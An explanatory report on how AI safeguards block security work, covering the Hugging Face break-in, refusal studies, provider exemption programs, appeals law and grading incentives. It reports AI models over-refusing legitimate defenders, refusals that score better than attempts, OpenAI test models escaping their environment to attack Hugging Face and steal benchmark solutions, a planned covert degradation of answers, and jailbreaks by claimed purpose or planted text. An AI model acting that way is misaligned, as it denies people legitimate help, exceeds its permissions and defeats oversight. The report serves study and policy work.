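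If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Those actions then skip review, so the reviewer can't wrongly block them, but each exception must be narrow or it will also let dangerous commands through.

### Asking less, or asking at irreversible steps

The tester experiment supports asking for permission less often. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, but it would have required asking about every command.

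Anthropic's other evidence is weaker because users chose whether to use auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Business customers who adopted auto mode also produced about 25% more pull requests, though the most active developers may have been the most likely to adopt it.

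It is better for agents to ask before irreversible steps because these are rare. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies use its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask four questions during a 500-action task, compared with about 36 at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. People might read four questions more carefully, but the testers' results early in their sessions give little reason to count on that.

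The user can also say whether they agreed to the action, which is what the classifier most often gets wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that people who carefully review every action may lose some safety by switching to auto mode. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

This approach needs a reliable way to recognize irreversible actions, and the 0.8% figure is a model's estimate from individual tool calls. The approach also needs a rule for when the user is away. Claude Code has one solution for commands that delete critical directories, such as the user's home directory. In September 2026, auto mode still sent these commands to the classifier, according to Anthropic. Newer versions ask the user in the terminal and show a two-minute countdown.

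If nobody answers in time, Claude Code denies the deletion and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered requests, Claude Code immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. Anthropic made the opposite change for the agent's ordinary questions. Claude Code used to continue by default if nobody answered, but now it waits unless the user sets a time limit.

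The evidence favors leaving routine actions to a sandbox or classifier and asking the user only about the few that can't be undone, with denial as the default if the user doesn't answer. That default works well for deletions, because the user can run the command later if the denial was wrong, but not when delay is harmful, as when an agent has to replace stolen passwords while an intruder is still active. A user who plans to leave an agent running on such a task should approve the urgent steps in advance.

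## Refusals to security teams during real and simulated attacks

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous agent that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

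The responders had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. (Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later count of about 17,600 recovered actions.) They wanted agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, they had to send a model large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards on the commercial models they tried first rejected those requests.

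They switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run it. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Another benefit, it says, was that none of the attacker data or the credentials in the logs left its systems.

The days saved came from using language models at all, so they don't measure how much the refusals delayed the team. Hugging Face hasn't said how many requests the safeguards blocked or how long the responders kept trying. The delay may have been short, because Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team switched quickly, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. He added that the first approach was also slower and more expensive, so the refusals may not have been the only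 reason to switch.

The disclosure doesn't name the providers. Mint, again citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was among the models tried, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names both Claude Opus and Fable. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's security requests, including one for a security scan.

According to the company, a monitoring system that uses an unnamed language model raised the alarm, and GLM-5.2 did the forensic analysis. The company stopped the intruder by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The refusals therefore made it harder to find out what had happened, which responders need to know in order to replace the right credentials. Some coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Mint's headline credits it with stopping the attack, and the Bulletin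 of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits it with helping to detect the breach.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with reduced cyber refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions.

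OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program for security work. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun containment and analysis with open models before the two companies made contact, so the access came too late for that first analysis. If the models that refused were another company's, the access couldn't have unblocked them either.

### A self-hosted model in reserve

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Self-hosting removes the provider's checks, which caused nearly all of the closed models' refusals in *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026). *CyberDualEval* tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones on 1,290 requests each, all about software with known vulnerabilities. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's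 filter or a switch to a fallback model, and only 28 came from the models themselves.

GLM 5.3, a later version of the model Hugging Face used, refused none of the 1,290 requests. A DeepSeek model refused five, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the service that hosted it, so a hosting service can still block a security team that uses an open-weight model.

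A company needs suitable hardware to run a reserve model, and readers who commented on the disclosure disagreed about how much. One doubted that a small company could manage without a top-end server, and another replied that four small machines would be enough, but neither offered test results. Mint reports that some US lawmakers want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so a company may also need a reserve model that its own rules will still allow next year.

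The model will read text that an intruder wrote, and without a provider's filters it may have less protection against prompt injection. It is safest to let the model read copies of the logs but not act on live systems. A team can rehearse by running the model on the logs of an old incident and checking whether it finds what human investigators found.

### What students asked for during a competition

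The Hugging Face case is a single example with no count of refusals. Campbell and colleagues had published a much larger set in March 2026: the 2,390 requests from the student competition. The students wrote these requests while professional attackers were targeting their systems, whereas earlier work such as *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) had measured false refusals on requests written for testing.

The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. System hardening and malware analysis had the highest refusal rates of any category, followed by vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). The study doesn't report how many requests each category contained, so the 43.8% for hardening could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

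Requests that contained at least one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as other requests. Students who said they were authorized, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were also refused more often. The paper gives only percentages for these groups, but approximate counts can be calculated from them.

| Requests | Refused | Implied number of requests |
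|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5% | 118 |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% | 2,272 |
| With stated authorization | 21.8% | 110 to 150 |
| Without stated authorization | 11.6% | 2,240 to 2,280 |
| With an attack word and stated authorization | 50.0% | 10 |

The 50% refusal rate for requests with both features is based on only about ten requests. Attack words also can't explain most of the refusals, since they appeared in about 36 of the 291 refused requests, or one in eight.

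Campbell and colleagues reached a similar view by training programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program given only the attack words and stated authorization in each request scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. They conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful content, which fits the learned triggers described earlier. The low score doesn't show that the words have no effect, because a word that appears in 5% of requests can't predict most refusals, even if it strongly affects the requests that contain it.

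### How reliable the labels are

A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list of stock phrases. The list includes "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which are also normal in a good answer about malware. If a model correctly told a student that a file was potentially malicious and explained how to remove it, the program would count that answer as a refusal.

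Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and counted 70 refusals. The program had labeled 100 of the replies as refusals, and its labels matched the researchers' on 80% of the 200. The program therefore wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed five refusals.

The overall refusal rate isn't necessarily an upper bound, although the researchers infer that all their published rates are. Half the replies in this sample carried a refusal label, compared with about one in eight in the full data, so missed refusals matter more in the full data. If the same error rates held there, about 102 of the 291 flags would be wrong and the program would have missed about 105 real refusals. These errors would nearly cancel, and the overall rate would stay close to 12%. The figures for malware and attack words are less reliable, because helpful answers on those subjects are the most likely to contain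 the stock phrases.

It's also unclear how well the 12.2% covers vague answers. The paper says the figure includes them along with refusals, but Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes it as outright refusals and says that vague answers would raise it. None of the published phrases would catch a vague answer without a disclaimer or apology.

### Whether stating authorization causes refusals

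Students who wrote "exploit" or mentioned their authorization were probably making different requests from students who didn't, and riskier requests may have prompted both the mention of authorization and the refusal. To test whether the statements of authorization contributed to refusals, Campbell and colleagues removed them from refused requests and tried the requests again. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

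This is weak evidence, because the researchers rewrote only the requests that models had refused, so the refusal rate could not rise. A model may also answer the same request differently on a second try, and the paper describes no control in which they resubmitted the original wording.

In the study's published example, a student preparing for a competition try-out asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Some caution over that request would be reasonable. The study counts every request as legitimate because of where it came from, so some of the 291 refusals it recorded may have been defensible.

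Saebo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a 50-task subset of their benchmark, giving models the same requests with and without an opening sentence about the user's purpose. The four versions of that sentence described a lab assignment, a job on a security team, a penetration test for a client, and a benchmark.

Every version of the sentence made Claude Opus 5.5 less helpful. It answered 53.4% of the safe requests without the sentence and between 37.0% and 50.7% with it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the DeepSeek model barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra instead became easier to misuse. It refused 54.5% of risky requests without the sentence, but only 20.8% when the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment.

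Stating a purpose can therefore backfire, as Campbell and colleagues suspected, but not on every model. They also report that the 2024 models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but not when the request contained attack words or claimed authorization. A responder who gets a refusal therefore has no reliable rule for rewording the request.

### Why log analysis looked safe

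The competition study found no refusals in log analysis, yet log analysis is the task that failed at Hugging Face. Most of this contradiction probably comes from how the study sorted requests. Its program checked each request against eight categories in a fixed order, with log analysis last, and used the first that matched. A student's request to search a log for malware therefore counted as malware analysis, one that mentioned an exploit counted as vulnerability assessment, and one that mentioned a breach counted as incident response.

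The log category included only log requests without any of those terms, so its 0% refusal rate applies only to the blandest ones. If the study had included Hugging Face's requests, they would almost certainly have fallen into one of the categories with refusal rates of 19% to 34%.

The requests also differed in content. Each student exchange was one message and one reply, while Hugging Face had to submit the attacker's actual commands and code in bulk. With that much material, even a filter with a low false-positive rate would probably block something. It is most likely to block the most dangerous code, which an investigator most needs to understand.

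A company testing whether a hosted model will help in an incident therefore has to include real attack code, not just ask it to summarize an ordinary server log.

### Do refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

Like Campbell and colleagues, Olejnik thinks refusals mainly hurt defenders, because attackers can use other models. He told Reuters this after the Hugging Face incident, in a report that CNA published as *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. He expects the defenders' disadvantage to grow as open-weight models improve.

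The incident is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a defender, since the responders faced restrictions and the intruder faced almost none. But we can't infer much from it about what attackers usually have. The intruder ran on models whose developer had reduced their safeguards for a test, including one that OpenAI never meant to release, and ordinary criminals can't get those models in that state.

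The results of Saebo and colleagues are more useful on that point. Their risky requests asked for working exploits, or for demonstrations that would bring an attacker close to one. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. The three open-weight models succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. An attacker refused by a closed model can therefore switch to an open-weight model and get a working result more than half the time.

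Defenders can also switch to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did. If these models are good enough for attackers, they are also good enough for much defensive work, so the burden is unequal only to the extent that defenders find it harder to switch, as they often will. An attacker chooses tools in advance and can wait for a better moment, whereas a responder may have to find hardware and get approval for new software while an intruder is inside. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders also risk having a provider flag their account during an incident. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business depends on open models, but the risk is plausible.

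The main counterargument is that attackers also claim to be defenders. CNA reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defense. The lab-assignment result for GPT-5.6 Terra shows how little effort such a trick can take. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three frontier models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions with a different introduction.

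Linder and colleagues conclude that a provider should judge the technical content of a request and give little weight to the stated purpose. Under their framework, the provider considers how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do and how much skill it normally takes. The provider weighs these factors against how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users ask for it.

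This approach seems to favor helping with Hugging Face's logs. Explaining what attack code did to a server gives little to the attacker who wrote it, and responders routinely need such explanations. They could still help a less skilled attacker who had obtained someone else's code. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which judging requests one at a time will miss.

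Current safeguards separate safe requests from risky ones crudely. Saebo and colleagues classed 587 of their requests as safe. Of these, 430 asked a model to find and explain a flaw, and 157 asked for a demonstration of limited use to an attacker. The five closed models that refused every risky request also refused all 157 requests for a demonstration.

Both models refused every risky request, but GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 requests to explain a flaw, while Opus 5.5 refused about 209. Opus 5.5's extra refusals therefore added no measurable safety in this test. The researchers counted a switch to a fallback model as a refusal and stopped the run there, so some of those users might still have got an answer.

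Providers have reasons to block too much. Forlini writes that in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after a report that someone had bypassed the cyber safeguards on one of them. After the attack, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that such safeguards had made defense harder. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that providers should control who gets which capabilities instead of removing the safeguards.

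### What would settle it

Nobody has yet measured how much either side loses. To measure the defenders' loss, researchers could give several teams the same intrusion to investigate and randomly assign each team a hosted model with its usual safeguards, the same model without them, or a self-hosted model. They could then compare how long each team takes to find the stolen credentials and how many it misses. Refusal rates can't replace these measurements, because they count a refusal that someone gets past with ten seconds of rewording the same as one that stops an investigation.

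The student competition could have provided a first estimate. Campbell and colleagues' methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. Any result would need careful interpretation, because weaker teams may ask for different kinds of help than stronger ones.

To measure how refusals affect attackers, professional testers could attempt the same break-in with and without a hosted model's safeguards. Participants in both experiments should be able to switch to an open-weight model at any time. Otherwise, the results would exaggerate how much refusals hinder attackers or defenders.

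Providers could add evidence from real use by publishing how many of the security requests they blocked came from verified defenders and how many came from accounts later linked to attacks. Those counts would still need to be weighted by harm. Linder and colleagues point out that the benefits of defensive help are spread across many users, while a small share of attacks does most of the damage.

Suppose a block delays a responder by two hours and an attacker by two days, and providers block 100 responders for every attacker. Defenders then lose 200 hours for every 48 that attackers lose. Blocking could still be worthwhile if two days is long enough for the attacker's targets to install a fix, but not if the attacker downloads another model that afternoon.

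## Exemptions and appeals for people who are wrongly blocked

A security team that a provider has wrongly blocked can switch to another model, as Hugging Face did. It can also appeal by asking the provider to reverse the block or to exempt the team from future ones. Both kinds of appeal became more important in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it had deliberately set to block some harmless requests.

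### What Fable 5's classifiers caught

Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and to a small group of security partners as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback and that users would see a notice whenever one happened. It also told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some benign requests at first.

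The 95% figure is weak evidence of accuracy. Some of the other 5% of sessions contained requests that Anthropic meant to catch, and the average covers every kind of user. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions belonged to security staff, and all 20 triggered a classifier, Fable 5 could still handle 98% of sessions alone. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US mistook the 5% for a false-positive rate. The same person reported that routine terms, such as references to publicly known software flaws, often triggered the fallback in the firm's own tests.

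Other security specialists had similar complaints. Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). He thought the classifiers were reacting to keywords. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", SC Media reported. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that his incident response and basic forensic work went to Opus 4.8.

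In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block, sorted into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. The benign group includes secure coding, incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. By that standard, Suiche and Lee were describing false positives. If Fable 5 was among the models that refused Hugging Face's logs, as Mint reported, that was probably a false positive too.

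These accounts don't show how often such blocks happened, because people rarely post about requests that went through. They also can't confirm Suiche's theory about keywords. Anthropic says it blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request for secure code could have fallen inside the margin, or the classifier could have misjudged it. Anthropic can fix the first problem by accepting more risk, but fixing the second requires a better classifier.

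### How the blocking changed

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with almost all biology requests blocked | No fallback in over 95% of sessions |
| July 1 | Return after a suspension, with a new cyber classifier | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's testing |
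| September 1 | Release of Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |

The July change followed the US export controls mentioned earlier. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

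Blocking this technique probably added little security. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5 is blocked, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic justifies the change by the safety margin. If a bypass works only for borderline requests, the more dangerous ones should still be blocked.

As a rough estimate from the August figure, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable for Fable 5. This assumes that the mix of requests stayed the same and that the new classifier still catches everything it should. The share of harmless biology requests that Fable 5 blocked is a different figure, and was presumably close to 100% at launch.

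Professional biologists gained less from the change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the September figure for cyber interventions. It also lists an 85% cut in interventions on medical and biology questions, which is probably the August change. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

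### What a fallback saves and what it can hide

A fallback gives the user an answer, which is usually better than a refusal. A student who asks Fable 5 about cell biology may not notice any difference in quality. An agent can also continue its task without recovering from an error.

One weak answer can affect everything an agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent is investigating a compromised server and a fallback model examines the intruder's program. If that model misses a second backdoor, the agent may declare the server clean. A refusal would have stopped the work, but the team would have known that nobody had examined the program. An unattended agent should therefore record which model handled each step, because nobody may be there to see an on-screen notice.

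Anyone testing the model needs the same record of fallbacks. Suppose Fable 5 solves 90% of the tasks in a test and the fallback model solves 60%. If 10% of the tasks trigger a fallback, the combined score is 87%. On a security test where 80% of the tasks trigger one, it is 66%. An evaluator who can see the fallbacks can report separate scores for the two models. Without that information, they would publish 66% as Fable 5's score. Even when fallbacks are visible, an evaluation can be incomplete. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private prompts because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

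Anthropic initially planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help, without telling the user, when a request appeared to concern the development of advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The burden on those few customers could be heavy. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would get worse answers.

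Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible. According to Willison, flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Without that information, a wrongly blocked customer would not have known there was anything to appeal, and might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

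### Getting an exemption in advance

Anthropic's main exemption for security work is the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the program originally loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models and now also includes Mythos models. The rules in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026.

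| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Main proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also evidence such as certifications, accreditation or past test reports | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
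| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Organizations must also attest to their security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and API keys replaced at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks and devices that the organization controls. Anthropic and the US government review Specialized Access applications together. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain prohibited for everyone.

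A rejected applicant can keep using the general models and apply again after seven days. While Anthropic reviews a request for a higher tier, it grants a lower one if the applicant qualifies, so some of their work can continue during a long review.

Anthropic warns approved members that its safeguards may still block permitted work. An email from Anthropic (2026) to one applicant explains what to do when this happens. The member checks that the request came from the approved organization and falls within the approved kind of work, then submits details through a form, and staff review the block. The email gives no deadline for that review, so members can't plan for how long it will take.

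The Defense Access program partly makes up for mistakes in the classifiers. It covers incident response and malware analysis, which overlap with the work on Anthropic's July list that Fable 5 was never supposed to block. The list and the program apply to different models, so they don't contradict each other. But a defender may still have to submit identity documents to do work that Anthropic considers harmless.

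OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, opened in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. As with Anthropic's program, verified users faced fewer obstacles in defensive work, but the rules against creating malware and unauthorized testing still applied.

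### Applying during a weekend break-in

Suppose a company discovers an intruder at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and a classifier blocks the company's first attempt to analyze the logs. The company immediately applies to Anthropic for an exemption. If Anthropic meets its two-day target, the decision arrives by 9 a.m. on Monday. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules promised an answer within two business days, which would have meant Tuesday. In the Hugging Face break-in, the intruder moved through several clusters over one weekend.

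The company applying could cause much of the delay itself. Only an owner or administrator of its Anthropic account can apply, and that person needs the company's registration number and has to confirm its security controls. Nobody can edit an application after submitting it. Once Anthropic approves an API customer, an administrator has to assign the access to a workspace other than the default one. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

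Hiring a security firm may not solve the problem, because the firm's own approval covers only work on its own systems. The firm needs a second approval to use Claude for clients. It can request this only after joining the program, and approval takes about a week. If the firm a company hires on Saturday lacks this second approval, it would break the rules by using its exemption on the company's logs.

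Decisions can come much faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved three hours later, though one case is weak evidence about typical waiting times. The newsletter also reports an impression that early approvals favored people with published work tied to an organization. Such a preference would put many corporate responders at a disadvantage, because their employers keep incidents confidential and they have little public work to show.

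OpenAI's online identity check might be quick enough for an individual responder, if verification gives that person the access they need. Getting access for a whole company would depend on reaching a representative on a Saturday. Hugging Face's experience is discouraging, because it joined OpenAI's program only after starting its analysis with an open-weight model.

Neither program is therefore a dependable way to get help during an incident, but either could help a company that enrolled beforehand and tested its access with real attack code.

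A provider could also offer emergency access, for example by letting a registered business analyze uploaded logs for 48 hours and checking the details afterwards. Attackers would claim emergencies too, so the access would have to exclude writing new exploits. That limit would make it less useful for testing whether a fix works, but the access would still have covered most of what Hugging Face needed.

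### How appeals get overloaded

There appear to be no public reports of anyone flooding an AI provider with false appeals, but honest applications have already slowed reviews. Anthropic says decisions on Red Team Access are taking longer than two weeks because so many people have applied.

A deliberate flood of false appeals would delay honest ones, just as the surge in confirmation requests delayed Waymo's cars. If a provider's staff could review 200 appeals a day and normally received 150, they would need 20 days to clear 1,000 false ones.

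Anthropic's application rules make it harder to flood the queue with applications. Each organization may submit only one application, must pass a business check, and must wait seven days after a rejection before trying again. To put 1,000 applications in the queue, an attacker would need 1,000 organizations that could reach the review. The rules also penalize honest mistakes. A company that applies from the wrong account has to start over from the right one, and a company that sends weak evidence may be rejected and have to wait a week to reapply.

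Attackers can also cause wrongful blocks. On a service that suspends accounts after complaints, someone could file a false report against a competitor. The report might take a minute to write, while the competitor loses access and spends hours proving its innocence. The provider's staff then have to review both the report and the appeal.

With AI agents, planted text could have the same effect without any report. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cyber checks on Claude Opus 5 examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected tools, and any of it can trigger a fallback. If an attacker put text that triggers the checks in a popular software library, agents at hundreds of companies might hit the same block, and each company could then file a justified appeal.

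This is an inference from how the checks work, and nobody has reported such an attack. But the possibility is one reason a provider shouldn't treat every surge in appeals as abuse. Staff could group appeals by the text that triggered the block, check a few by hand and decide the rest together. Waymo can now do something similar by marking a whole region as blacked out.

Stricter proof requirements keep out false applicants but also exclude some honest ones. A small testing firm that lacks a recognized accreditation or similar credential can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with offensive security certifications. That tier is closed to individuals, so a skilled tester who works alone can't qualify. Eligibility can also depend on which product someone uses. In a forum thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*,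 a user of the coding tool Cursor asked how to apply and learned that the program was open to Cursor's enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

Privacy requirements can also keep organizations from getting an exemption. Anthropic's original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations that had arranged for the company to store none of their data. The current program still requires data retention by default, with exceptions for some customers. A hospital or law firm that has promised clients not to let outsiders keep their files may therefore have to choose between keeping that promise and getting the exemption.

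Suppose 900 honest users and 100 attackers want access, and half of the honest users are small firms. A new proof requirement stops 90 of the attackers but also deters 40% of the small firms, which keeps out 180 honest users. That could be justified for access to exploit development, where one attacker might do great damage, but not for help with reading logs. The provider may also underestimate how many honest users it keeps out, because firms that never apply don't appear in its count of rejections.

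### What European platform law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has rules for both wrongful blocks and abusive appeals. They apply to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, that store information for their users and distribute it to the public. They don't govern AI agents in general, so a classifier that stops a private request to a model would normally fall outside them, though a site where people publicly share models or agents might be covered. The law exempts most small companies from these duties.

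Article 20 requires platforms to give users at least six months to challenge certain decisions free of charge, including decisions to remove their content or suspend their account because the platform considers the content illegal or against its terms. People who reported content can also complain if the platform rejects their report. The platform has to handle complaints in a timely and non-arbitrary way, reverse wrong decisions without undue delay, and have qualified staff supervise the process. It can't decide complaints by automated means alone.

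A similar rule for AI providers would give blocked users a right to human review, which Anthropic's current program offers only in part. It might not help during a weekend break-in, since "timely" doesn't specify a number of hours. The requirement for human supervision also limits how much a platform can automate when it receives many appeals.

Under Article 23, if someone frequently files reports or complaints that are manifestly unfounded, the platform must warn them and then suspend the processing of their submissions for a reasonable period. The law's introductory text explains that "manifestly" means a layperson could see the problem without detailed analysis. Before the suspension, the platform has to consider how many unfounded submissions the person made, what share of their total submissions these were, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

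Most of the evidence on how platforms use these articles comes from the platforms themselves. The law requires them to publish how many complaints they received, the median time they took to decide, how many decisions they reversed, and how many people they suspended for unfounded reports or complaints. These figures can't show how much abuse the platforms missed, because a platform that suspends nobody may have no abusive complainants or may not be looking for them. They also don't show whether suspending abusers helped platforms decide honest users' complaints faster.

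An AI provider that copied Article 23 could stop one person from filing hundreds of baseless appeals. It would have more trouble stopping an attacker who filed one appeal from each of 1,000 accounts, because no single account would look like a frequent offender. Technical disputes would also be difficult, since a layperson usually can't tell whether a request to analyze malware is legitimate. The provider would need to consider the share of appeals that are unfounded as well as the total, because a security team that a classifier wrongly blocks 50 times in a day has good reason to file 50 appeals.

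## When refusing scores better than attempting the task

An agent can learn to decline work it could have done, and an appeal that reverses a single block does not correct this. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If refusals score better than attempts, training favors refusing, even on legitimate tasks that the agent would often complete.

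### The refusal threshold

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for success, deducts *c* points for a failed attempt and gives *r* points for a refusal. A safety gate also flags each attempt with probability *f*, and a flag costs *L* points whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, an attempt earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *fL*.

Attempting pays only if this is more than *r*, which means that

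*p* > (*r* + *c* + *fL*) / (1 + *c*).

With *r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.2, *f* = 0.05 and *L* = 4, refusing scores better than attempting when the chance of success is below 0.7/1.2, or 58%. With no credit for refusing (*r* = 0), that threshold falls to 33%. The credit is therefore the only reason an agent that maximizes its score would refuse tasks with a chance of success between 33% and 58%.

The table builds up the threshold one element at a time.

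| Scoring rule | Chance of success above which attempting pays |
|---|---|
| A failed attempt costs 0.2 | 17% |
| The gate also flags 5% of attempts, at 4 points each | 33% |
| A refusal also earns 0.3 | 58% |
| The flag rate doubles to 10% | 75% |
| The flag rate reaches 17.5% | Attempting never pays |

Some of these refusals are reasonable. If a failed attempt does real damage and *c* measures that damage fairly, the agent should decline a task it has a 10% chance of completing. Credit for refusing also makes sense when the request is harmful, but it causes over-refusal when the grader can't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones and rewards refusing both.

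The last row describes strategic paralysis, which is more likely in long tasks. If a gate has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step, a twenty-step task has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If being flagged lowers the agent's score by 4 points, refusing scores better even when the agent would certainly complete the task.

A heavy penalty for failure can create an incentive to refuse even when refusals earn no credit. Without flags, a penalty of 0.2 and a credit of 0.3 put the threshold at 42%. A penalty of about 0.71 with no credit gives the same threshold.

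### Tests that reward guessing

Most public tests create the opposite incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make up answers partly because common grading punishes them for abstaining. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

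In one study of ten widely used benchmarks, nine give no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code change passes a project's tests. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

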